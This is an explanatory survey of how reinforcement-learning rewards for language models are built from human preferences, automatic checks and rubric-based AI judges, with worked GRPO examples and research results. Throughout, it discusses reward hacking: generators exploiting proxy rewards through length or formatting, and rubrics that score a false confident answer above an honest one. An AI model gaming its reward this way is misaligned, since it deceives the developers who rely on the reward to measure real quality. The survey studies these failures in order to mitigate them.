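# Reward systems that mix human preferences with objective quality metrics, and AI judges whose rubrics change during training

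## How rewards are built from preferences, metrics and rubrics

After a language or image model is trained on a large body of data, its developers usually refine it with reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a procedure gives it a numerical score, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is the reward, and the model being trained is the generator, which most papers call the policy.

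The reward is easy to define for an arithmetic problem with one right answer. Nobody has a formula for the quality of medical advice or an illustration, so developers approximate it with a model of human preferences, an automatic check, or a second AI model that grades outputs against written criteria, often in combination. Researchers don't yet know how far any of these methods stays trustworthy once a generator trains on it.

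### Scores from human choices

Human labellers mostly compare. A labeller sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Turning thousands of such choices into a score for a single output takes a statistical model, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two:

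P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two outputs of equal quality each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead in quality raises the better output's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. A preference reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces the score r. Training minimises −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the labelled pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen outputs above those of rejected ones. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

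The labels are very noisy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) simulated labellers in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by feeding a large reward model's scores into this formula, and 33.6% of their 300,000 labels differed from those a noiseless labeller would have given. A single score also doesn't show why a response received it. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a developer who trains on preferences in bulk gives up fine control over what the reward favours, and that the reward model may learn to reward length or formatting.

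### Scores from fixed procedures

An objective metric, or check, is a score computed by a fixed procedure, such as running code against its tests, comparing a final answer with the known one, counting words, or detecting objects in an image. Reinforcement learning on checks of correctness is called RLVR, short for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Wolfe credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned reward model and so supports longer training. RLVR works only where a program can check the outcome.

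Even a check for correct answers covers less than the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the usual example of a test that looks only at the final answer, and so gives full marks to both a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

### Scores from a judge and a rubric

A judge is a language model that scores outputs. Developers can ask it for a mark out of ten, but judges have known biases, such as giving higher scores to long answers and to their own. A rubric narrows the judge's task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for assessing a response. In training, each criterion normally carries a weight, and the rubric is often specific to one prompt. An expert may write the rubric, or developers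 may use another model, called the rubric writer.

Suppose a user describes chest pain. A rubric might give weight 5 to telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 to naming the warning signs of a heart attack and 2 to plain wording. The judge returns yes or no on each criterion, and the score is

score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) train on this formula and note that an objective check is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can verify. They also try giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, so that the judge weights the criteria itself. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) allow negative weights for faults and divide by the sum of the positive weights alone, so a bad enough response can score below zero.

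Verdicts on individual criteria hold more information than a pairwise preference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if two responses are scored with the same rubric, comparing their totals gives a pairwise preference. But the preference alone isn't enough to recover the verdicts on each criterion.

### From scores to training

Most work on rubric rewards trains with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The earlier standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the generator, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the expectation. Each output then gets an advantage:

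advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Another term limits the size of each update, and a second penalises the generator for moving far from a reference copy of itself.

Take four responses to the chest-pain question. Their mean score is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.21.

| Response | Ambulance (5) | Warning signs (3) | Plain wording (2) | Score | Advantage |
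|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | met | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| B | met | met | missed | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| C | met | missed | missed | 0.5 | −0.94 |
| D | missed | met | met | 0.5 | −0.94 |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others for that prompt. A score of 0.5 that counts against a response in one group would count in its favour in a weaker group.

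Now suppose all four responses score 1.0, or all four score zero. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, and the generator learns nothing from the prompt even though the judge has graded every response. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This problem, called advantage collapse, is the main practical complaint against rubrics that stay the same while the generator improves.

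When the scores in a group are nearly equal, GRPO turns small differences into large advantages because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If three responses score 1.0 and the fourth scores 0.8, the advantages are 0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth. Missing one criterion of weight 2 therefore produces an advantage larger in magnitude than any in the table. If the judge was wrong about that criterion, the response with the most influence on the update was scored incorrectly.

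Responses C and D show a different weakness, since they tie at 0.5 even though only C sends the user to hospital. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, trace such ties to the weighted sum. A weight sets how much a criterion should count but doesn't measure how sharply its verdict separates the responses being compared. They borrow a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates responses, then infers the quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts. With a 4-billion-parameter generator, this raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets by 1.7 points over GRPO on the weighted sum. The gain is modest, comes from one training run per condition, and is again measured with a rubric.

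### Why every such score is a proxy

Whatever its source, the reward differs from what the developer wants. Wang and colleagues call this difference the proxy gap. Training searches for outputs with high reward, and some of those outputs have the largest gap. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward but fails to improve, or even worsens, what the reward was meant to measure.

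Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to track the true score while a generator trained on a proxy, but enough human labels would have cost too much. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised against each proxy in two ways: best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and reinforcement learning, here PPO, which changes the generator itself.

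In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy went on. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. Two simple curves fitted:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gain and β the later loss. Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping point, which is d = α/2β for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Past that point more training does harm, and the harm doesn't show up in the proxy score. The authors chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000.

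Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More labels also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance. The authors warn that this result may depend on their settings.

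Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs that leave the range on which the proxy was trained. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy rewards length without limit and the generator ends up writing answers longer than any reader wants. If the proxy were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would keep growing, though more slowly than the proxy.

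The rise and fall in true score has held up better than the exact curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. It found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The original paper acknowledges that a gold model isn't a person, so its experiment leaves out a gap that also exists in real training, between what labellers choose and what people want.

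Collecting more preferences helps, but its returns diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score for their smallest proxy. Log M explained 99.0%, and a linear fit in M explained 57.1%. If the law holds, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would yield about 40% more improvement. The experiments selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model rather than training the generator, so the law still needs to be tested in full training.

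Another remedy is to update or replace the evaluator during training. *DeepSeekMath* tried continually training the reward model on the generator's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, should add βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that every new reward model learns from fresh labels given by the true source. The result doesn't automatically apply to a rubric that a language model rewrites during training, because the rubric may have no such source behind it.

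### Discrimination and validity

A reward can fail separately on discrimination, which is its ability to give different scores to different outputs, and on validity, which is whether the higher-scoring output is actually better. A rubric that every response satisfies has no discrimination, even if its criteria are sensible. A criterion that rewards an even number of words would give different scores within most groups of responses, but it would have no validity.

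*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the distinction between validity and discrimination. Validity corresponds to the paper's accuracy, the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, and discrimination to its reward variance, the spread of scores over the outputs that the generator is likely to produce. The paper proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount. The bound scales with the variance to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth. For a simplified kind of generator, the paper also shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a much less accurate one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small differences in score, but it can't separate outputs with equal scores.

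How well a reward separates outputs depends on the generator as well as on the reward. Razin and colleagues show that one reward model can separate the outputs of one generator and barely separate those of another. The same problem arises as a single generator trains. Ding and colleagues describe rubrics that are too strict at the start, when nearly every response fails, and too lax later, when nearly every response passes.

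Restoring a rubric's ability to separate responses does not by itself make the rubric more valid, and an invalid rubric can be worse than none. *C2* (2026) measured how often two judges, Tulu3 and Qwen3, picked the preferred response from a pair. Without a rubric, Tulu3 was right 50.3% of the time and Qwen3 61.0%. Good rubrics raised these rates to 58.5% and 74.7%, while bad ones lowered them to 39.6% and 49.3%. Part of that contrast is built in, because GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one. The drop below the no-rubric baseline still shows that judges follow bad criteria.

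Some measures combine the two properties. Shan and Shao describe a system that refines rubrics by the gap in score between preferred and dispreferred responses, which is wide only when a rubric has both. Ding and colleagues measure the properties separately, rewarding the rubric writer for the standard deviation of its rubric's scores and for the rubric's similarity to one prepared beforehand. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite search queries, tests rubrics before training. It admits a rubric only if the scores separate good rewrites from ordinary ones in the order that experts prefer and also track human labels on held-out examples. A rubric that passes on the sample may still drift on the wider population, so the plan is for experts to regrade from time to time.

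### Four approaches

Researchers have tried four ways of making these rewards more trustworthy. Some add objective checks to a preference score, hoping to catch outputs that fool the reward model. Others keep the rubric fixed during training and focus on writing it well and using a stronger judge. A more recent approach adds or reweights criteria as the generator changes. The most ambitious approach, co-evolution, trains the rubric writer or the judge alongside the generator. These methods can be combined, and several researchers work on more than one.

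The disagreements are largely empirical. Adding a second reward signal may stop reward hacking, or the generator may learn to satisfy both signals without doing what was intended. It is unclear how much a generator can gain by gaming a judge whose rubric never changes. Rewriting the rubric during training might prevent such gaming, but it risks judge drift, a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human judgement they are meant to represent. To show that refined rubrics produce better generators, researchers need a reference judge, a stronger evaluator that was not used in training.

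## The case for adding objective checks to human preferences

Preference reward models and objective checks tend to fail on different outputs. A reward model can score any response, but it is trained on the choices of people who often picked the longer or better-presented answer without checking its facts. An objective check covers only what a program can test, but elegant style doesn't affect its result. The argument for combining them is that a generator should then have fewer ways to raise its reward without doing the task better.

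Preference models make systematic errors as well as random ones. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six reward models on the hard chat questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark that sets correctness against style. Each question pairs a better response with a worse one, so guessing would score 50%. The six models scored between 19.9% and 35.1%. Random errors would have left them near 50%, so some feature of the worse responses must have systematically led the models to rate them higher.

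Objective checks err in the other direction. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared several evaluators on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard for programs to mark, often because the answer has a complex format.

| Evaluator | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% |
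| Reward model, pass mark of 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, pass mark of 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The best checker is a better pass-or-fail test than the reward model with a pass mark of 7, which accepts fewer correct answers and still accepts 18.1% of wrong ones. The reward model adds a graded score, which can separate responses that get the same verdict from the checker.

### Agentic Reward Modeling

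Peng and colleagues built a system that adds check scores to a preference score:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r_RM is the preference score from ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Each a_i is the score from one check, λ and w_i are weights, and the sum includes only the checks that suit the prompt.

A language model acts as a router and picks which checks to run. It has two available, one for facts and one for explicit constraints such as length or format, and its instructions describe each check and when to use it. A request to explain the French Revolution in under 200 words would need both.

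Checking every claim in a response separately takes many searches, so the factuality agent compares two responses at a time. It lists the points on which they contradict each other, writes a search query for each point, gathers evidence from either Google or the language model's internal knowledge, and then scores both responses against that evidence. This saves searches, but if both responses make the same mistake, there is no contradiction to look up.

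The constraint agent extracts the explicit constraints from the prompt and writes a Python function to test each one. If a function crashes, the agent sends the error message back to the language model to fix the code. The score is the share of constraints the response meets. The repair step doesn't catch code that runs but tests the wrong thing.

Only part of this is strictly objective. The constraint code is a fixed procedure once the model has written it. The factuality agent relies by default on a language model's memory, so it is closer to an AI judge following a careful procedure.

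The last step adds everything up, with λ and every w_i set to 1. Peng and colleagues tested the result on RM-Bench, the knowledge questions of JudgeBench, and IFBench, a set of 444 instruction-following pairs that they built. ArmoRM alone averaged 56.5%. The combined system averaged 63.2% with small open models running the checks and 72.5% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 69.1% for DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The IFBench gain deserves some caution because an automated test of the constraints picked the better response in each pair, and the constraint agent applies a similar test.

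To find out what each agent contributed, the researchers replaced it with a single request for GPT-4o mini to score the response directly. They also tried ideal routing, which calls only the check that suits each benchmark.

| System | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Factuality agent replaced | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Constraint agent replaced | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
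| Both replaced | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Ideal routing | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

The benefit comes from the checking procedure rather than from adding another model's scores. ArmoRM alone averages about 55.7 on RM-Bench, and adding two direct scores from GPT-4o mini gives 55.4. An irrelevant check can also lower scores slightly, since RM-Bench scores rose a little without the constraint agent. Routing mattered far more for the version with small open models, where ideal routing raised the JudgeBench score from 52.9 to 73.1.

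Letting the factuality agent search Google lowered the GPT-4o mini version's overall score from 72.5 to 70.3 and its JudgeBench score from 68.2 to 60.7. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained irrelevant material.

Ranking prepared pairs is easier than guiding a generator, so the study also used the combined reward for selecting responses and for training. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and the reward picked one. The combined reward picked better responses than ArmoRM on a trivia benchmark and two instruction-following benchmarks, even when the responses came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one running the checks.

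The researchers trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. A 7-billion-parameter model generated eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions, and the researchers used the reward to select the best and worst of each eight. The small open models ran the checks.

| Reward that chose the pairs | TriviaQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | IFEval (constraints) | CELLO (instructions) |
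|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| ArmoRM plus checks | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 |

Training on preferences alone lowered the model's TriviaQA score by 3.2 points, and adding the checks raised it above its original level. The results were more mixed when the pairs came from other models' responses. The combined reward again did better than ArmoRM on TriviaQA and IFEval, but slightly worse on TruthfulQA and CELLO.

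Both experiments optimized only mildly against the reward. The researchers chose the DPO pairs once, before training, so training never selected among the generator's later outputs for a higher combined score. They skipped full reinforcement learning because of its cost.

### What equal weights mean

Even when every weight is 1, a signal's influence on the combined reward depends on its scale. Suppose preference scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a check returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Response A has a preference score of 3.0 and fails the check. Response B scores 1.5 and passes. The sum favours A by 3.0 to 2.5. If the preference scores are first divided by 2, so that their standard deviation is 1, the same weights favour B by 1.75 to 1.5.

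If the preference score comes from a Bradley-Terry model, its units can help in choosing a weight. A check with weight 1 offsets at most a one-point lead, which corresponds to a 73% preference. A check for factual errors needs a weight of about 2.9 to outweigh a 95% preference.

Peng and colleagues give no range for ArmoRM's scores and don't mention rescaling them, so it's unclear how much each signal counted, even with equal weights. If ArmoRM's scores vary by much less than 1, the checks decided most comparisons. If they vary by much more, the checks mattered mainly when ArmoRM's scores were close. The scale of the factuality score is also unclear, because Peng and colleagues describe it as running from 0 to 1 but prompt the language model for a number from 1 to 10. The gains on the benchmarks tested are real, but they don't show that equal weights would suit another reward model.

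GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a signal's influence depends on how much it varies within a group of responses. *Decomposer* (2026), a system that turns written music into programs, warns that a component with high variance can dominate a weighted sum even when the developer meant the others to count. A check that half the responses pass has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that 95% pass has a standard deviation of 0.22. In a plain sum, the check therefore loses influence to the preference score as the generator improves during training.

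### Ways of combining the signals

Developers have several alternatives to the plain sum. The table applies them to responses A and B, where p is the preference score and c is the check result.

| Rule | Reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | p + c | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Rescaled sum | p/2 + c | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Gate | p if c = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Constraint (target 0.9, multiplier 2) | p + 2(c − 0.9) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
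| Transformation before summing | log σ(p − 1.5) + log q | −2.50 | −0.80 |
| Separate normalisation | z(p) + z(c) | 0 | 0 |

In the transformation row, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and q is the probability that the response is acceptable on the checked property. Here, q is 0.9 after a pass and 0.1 after a failure. In the last row, z is a signal's distance from the group mean in standard deviations. The group contains only A and B.

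**Fitted weights.** A developer who keeps the sum can learn the weights from examples. OpenAI did this for safety training, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. A language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 statements is true of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". The total reward is

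R_total = R_rm + Σ w_i · φ_i

where R_rm is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness and each φ_i is a feature based on those probabilities. To fit the weights, the researchers generate responses whose correct order they already know. For a request that the model should refuse, the set might contain an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and a response with the forbidden content. They then look for weights under which the total reward puts the responses in the right order. Because the reward model's score is part of the total, the weights adjust to its scale.

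The trained model scored 97.1 on a measure combining safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. Much of its advantage over the human-feedback baseline came from refusing fewer harmless requests. However, a language model still has to apply the rules. On a hand-labelled set of 518 responses, the largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, while the smallest judged 43.8% correctly. Reinforcement learning also tends to produce responses unlike the synthetic ones used for fitting, and the fit may not hold for them.

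A **gate** counts one signal only if the other meets a condition. In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues explain why giving an objective more weight may not be enough to prioritize it. When one objective is much easier than another, the generator often improves on the easy one whatever the weights. They therefore count the easy reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold. In their experiments, this improved the priority objective more than increasing its weight did.

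When p comes from a preference model, the simple gate in the table can reward a failing response more than a passing one. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so a response that passes the check with a preference score of −1 would earn less than one that fails and gets 0. Tao and colleagues avoid this in their method, HERO, by rescaling the reward model's scores separately for passing and failing responses, so that failures lie between −α and α and passes between 1 − β and 1 + β. With α and β at 0.1, a failure earns at most 0.1 and a pass at least 0.9. The ranges don't overlap as long as α + β is below 1.

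HERO did much better than either signal alone on hard-to-verify maths. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 after training with HERO, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. HERO's lead over the checker may be this large partly because the checker was weak. Tao and colleagues say their baseline used the math_verify library, and in their own comparison of checkers, a version with that name accepted only 38.6% of correct answers, while the best checker accepted 68.4%.

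The design also prevents advantage collapse when every response fails, because the reward model still ranks the failures. But the narrow range offers little protection in such a group, because GRPO's normalisation enlarges the small differences and the reward model's scores alone determine which wrong answers GRPO reinforces.

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) uses a stricter gate. It takes the minimum of three pass-or-fail checks, on format, length and diversity, so strength in one area can't make up for failure in another. But a response that passes two checks gets the same zero as one that passes none, so the generator learns nothing from a group in which no response passes all three.

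Constrained training replaces the weight with a target. The developer maximises one reward while keeping the average of each other reward above a threshold, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes. To train a generator this way, developers usually add a term μ(c − b) for each check, where b is the target pass rate. The multiplier μ rises while the pass rate is below the target and falls once it is above. B overtakes A when μ exceeds 1.5, so the method in effect searches for a large enough weight. But it controls only the average, so a target of 90% allows a tenth of outputs to fail, and these failures may all be on the hardest prompts.

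Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints in 2023 to limit overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts their method to a single learned reward model. The adapted method first trains a generator without a KL penalty and plots the gold score against the proxy score to find the proxy score at which the gold score peaks. It then trains a new generator to reach that proxy score while staying as close as possible to its starting point. This targets the peak that Gao and colleagues measured, but finding it requires a gold score, which ordinary training lacks.

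**Transformation before summing.** In a plain sum, a very high score on one property can make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, reduce this by transforming each preference score before adding:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough. The expression is the log of the probability that a labeller would prefer the response to the reference. If the judgements are independent, the sum of these logs is the log of the probability that the response is good on every property.

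A balanced response might beat its reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a lopsided one beats it 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total. After the transformation, the comparison is 0.81 to 0.45, so training favors the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

The transformation also limits the reward for improving a response that is already very good. With a KL penalty weight of 1, raising the win rate from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a response's relative probability by 10 under raw scores, but by only 1.01 after the transformation. That should discourage a generator from pursuing extreme scores, where the reward model is least reliable. In training for helpfulness and harmlessness, where both signals were preference models, the transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every KL penalty tried.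 With a strict check, a failing response has a probability of zero, and the log of zero is minus infinity, so the rule becomes a gate unless the developer allows for mistakes by the check, as the value of 0.1 does in the table.

GRPO normally adds the rewards and then normalises the total. Liu and colleagues show that this can hide differences between groups, using an example with two responses per group and two pass-or-fail checks. In one group the responses' totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, although the better response in the second group passed twice as many checks. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them, then normalises the sum across the batch. Before the batch normalisation, the advantages in the second group are −1.41 and 1.41.

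On maths problems from the AIME competition, GDPO raised accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3 points for one model and up to 2.3 for another. Other papers have adopted it, including *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) for search and *APE* (2026) for rewriting image prompts. The original paper's main experiments combine objective rewards such as correctness, format and length, so they don't test mixing them with human preferences.

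The last row of the table shows a problem with such a mixture. Normalising within the group discards the size of each gap, so A's lead in preference counts exactly as much as B's pass and the two responses tie. They would still tie if A led by 0.01 or by 10. Normalising each signal separately stops a signal from dominating because of its scale, but it can also enlarge differences too small to mean anything.

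Researchers disagree about a simpler remedy, dropping the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found that this didn't help in their tool-use task, where the correctness reward improved but the format reward failed to converge. The mismatch in scale may explain the result, since correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) drop the division in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, where all signals run from 0 to 1, and report that their tests support the choice.

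### When one signal stops separating outputs

A signal that gives every response in a group the same score has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight. If a judge adds s to every response's total, the group's mean also rises by s, so the advantages don't change.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran into a nearly constant judge in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They train a planner that writes out reasoning, which a second, frozen model uses to produce the final answer or program. A check marks the result. The researchers also measure uplift, the frozen model's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. The reward is

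R = 0.5 × (check result) + 0.5 × (reasoning quality) × (uplift)

The reward model for reasoning quality was trained on 6,000 groups, each with one good piece of reasoning and several versions with planted errors. An off-the-shelf language model, tried as a replacement with the same rubric, gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples, or 95.5%. At that rate, if the scores were independent, about 69% of groups of eight would contain only top scores. In those groups, the quality term drops out of the formula, and the ranking depends only on the check and the uplift.

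| Reward | Average on four code benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Check only | 52.28 |
| Check + quality | 51.55 |
| Quality × uplift, no check | 52.69 |
| Check + quality × uplift | 54.89 |
| Check + judge's score × uplift | 51.54 |

Adding the trained quality score directly to the check did slightly worse than using the check alone. The difference is small enough to be noise, but there is no sign of a benefit. The quality score helped only when it was multiplied by a measurement of whether the reasoning was useful. Even a sensible, well-trained second signal can add nothing if the developer combines it badly with the first.

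When uplift is negative, multiplying it by the quality score means that higher quality lowers the reward. Polished reasoning that misleads the frozen model therefore gets a lower reward than sloppy reasoning that misleads it equally. A developer may want this, since persuasive errors are worse.

When a judge's scores are nearly constant, GDPO would magnify a rare, mistaken deduction rather than fix the problem, much as GRPO does when a single reward barely varies.

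### Mixed rewards in newer systems

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) relied on language models that are now several generations old, and its router could choose only between two agents that people had designed. Newer systems still call different checks for different prompts, but leave more of the design to language models. *RLAR* (2026) prompts a model to propose three to five ways of scoring a task, drawing on explicit rules and standard text metrics, and then to write the Python code for a metric.

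Weng and colleagues do the design work before training starts. For each prompt, GPT-5 writes a rubric and a smaller model writes code for any constraints that a program can test. During training, a judge gives a rubric score s_r and a separate overall score s_g, while the code returns the share of constraints met, s_c. When a prompt has testable constraints, the reward is

R = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α)

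Without such constraints, s_c is omitted and the denominator becomes 1 + α. The weight α falls steadily during training, on the theory that a general impression is most useful early on. The paper doesn't test other schedules.

This formula uses the judge's overall score in place of a human preference model. The study compares it with a human preference model by training the same 7-billion-parameter generator on each reward, with identical prompts and settings.

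| Reward | IFEval (constraints) | WritingBench (writing) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Preference reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Rubric + overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric + overall score + code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

This experiment supports adding objective checks. Training on preferences improved the writing by 8.3 points but made the generator slightly worse at following explicit constraints. Adding code-based checks to the judge's scores raised constraint-following by 3.5 points without making the writing worse. Unlike the DPO experiment, this one used reinforcement learning, with the reward scoring new outputs for about 800 steps.

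The experiment did not add the code checks to the preference reward model itself, which would have been the most direct test. The largest gain was on IFEval, which measures the same kind of surface constraint that the code checks. When the researchers used their rewards to rank prepared responses on RewardBench v2, which covers a wider range of qualities, adding the code checks raised scores by 0.4 to 0.8 points, mostly in the category for precise instructions.

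Putting every signal on the same scale doesn't determine what to do when they conflict. With α at 1, a response that gets full marks from the judge but fails every coded constraint earns 0.67. So does a response that meets every constraint and gets half marks from the judge on both scores. Once α has fallen to zero, the first response earns 0.50 and the second earns 0.75. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't handle severe disagreement between signals differently. They also cite 2026 technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large developers now use rubric-based and programmatic rewards, so how the signals are combined already matters outside research experiments.

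## The case for a fixed rubric and a strong judge

A developer who combines several signals has to decide what happens when the signals disagree. Other researchers put most of their effort into a single signal. They write a detailed rubric for each prompt, freeze it before training, and have a capable language model apply it.

The main advantage of a fixed rubric is that people can inspect it. A doctor can read, correct and approve a short rubric, but not the billions of parameters that hold what a preference reward model has learned. Her approval covers every score the generator receives, as long as the judge applies the criteria properly. If a language model rewrites the rubric halfway through training, her approval doesn't cover the scores given under the new version.

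Freezing the rubric also keeps scores comparable. If the average rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the judge found more criteria met, whereas with changing criteria the same rise could come from an easier rubric. A frozen rubric also prevents the generator from influencing the criteria. When a rubric writer revises criteria after seeing the generator's outputs, a recurring flaw that looks like a strength can become a criterion.

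A frozen rubric keeps its faults too, so the case for freezing it depends on repairing them before training. Reviewers can find some faults by reading the rubric. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared rubrics from three language models with human-revised ones on 200 training examples. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that reviewers mainly tightened criteria that were vague or too easy to meet. Reviewers can also notice what a rubric leaves out. In the collections that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analysed, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, and only 8.6% was on criteria that reward it for avoiding something.

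Other faults are more serious. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that can't be answered from the available evidence, so an honest response has to say that the evidence is insufficient. In one example, a response that asserted a probability of exactly 0.0% scored 64 points higher than the honest one.

### Turning reference answers into rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues wanted expert knowledge in their rubrics without paying experts to write one for every prompt. They gave a language model questions with existing reference answers, using GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. The model wrote a rubric for each question and labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid. The resulting datasets contain 20,166 medical questions and 20,625 science questions, with about 7.5 criteria per question.

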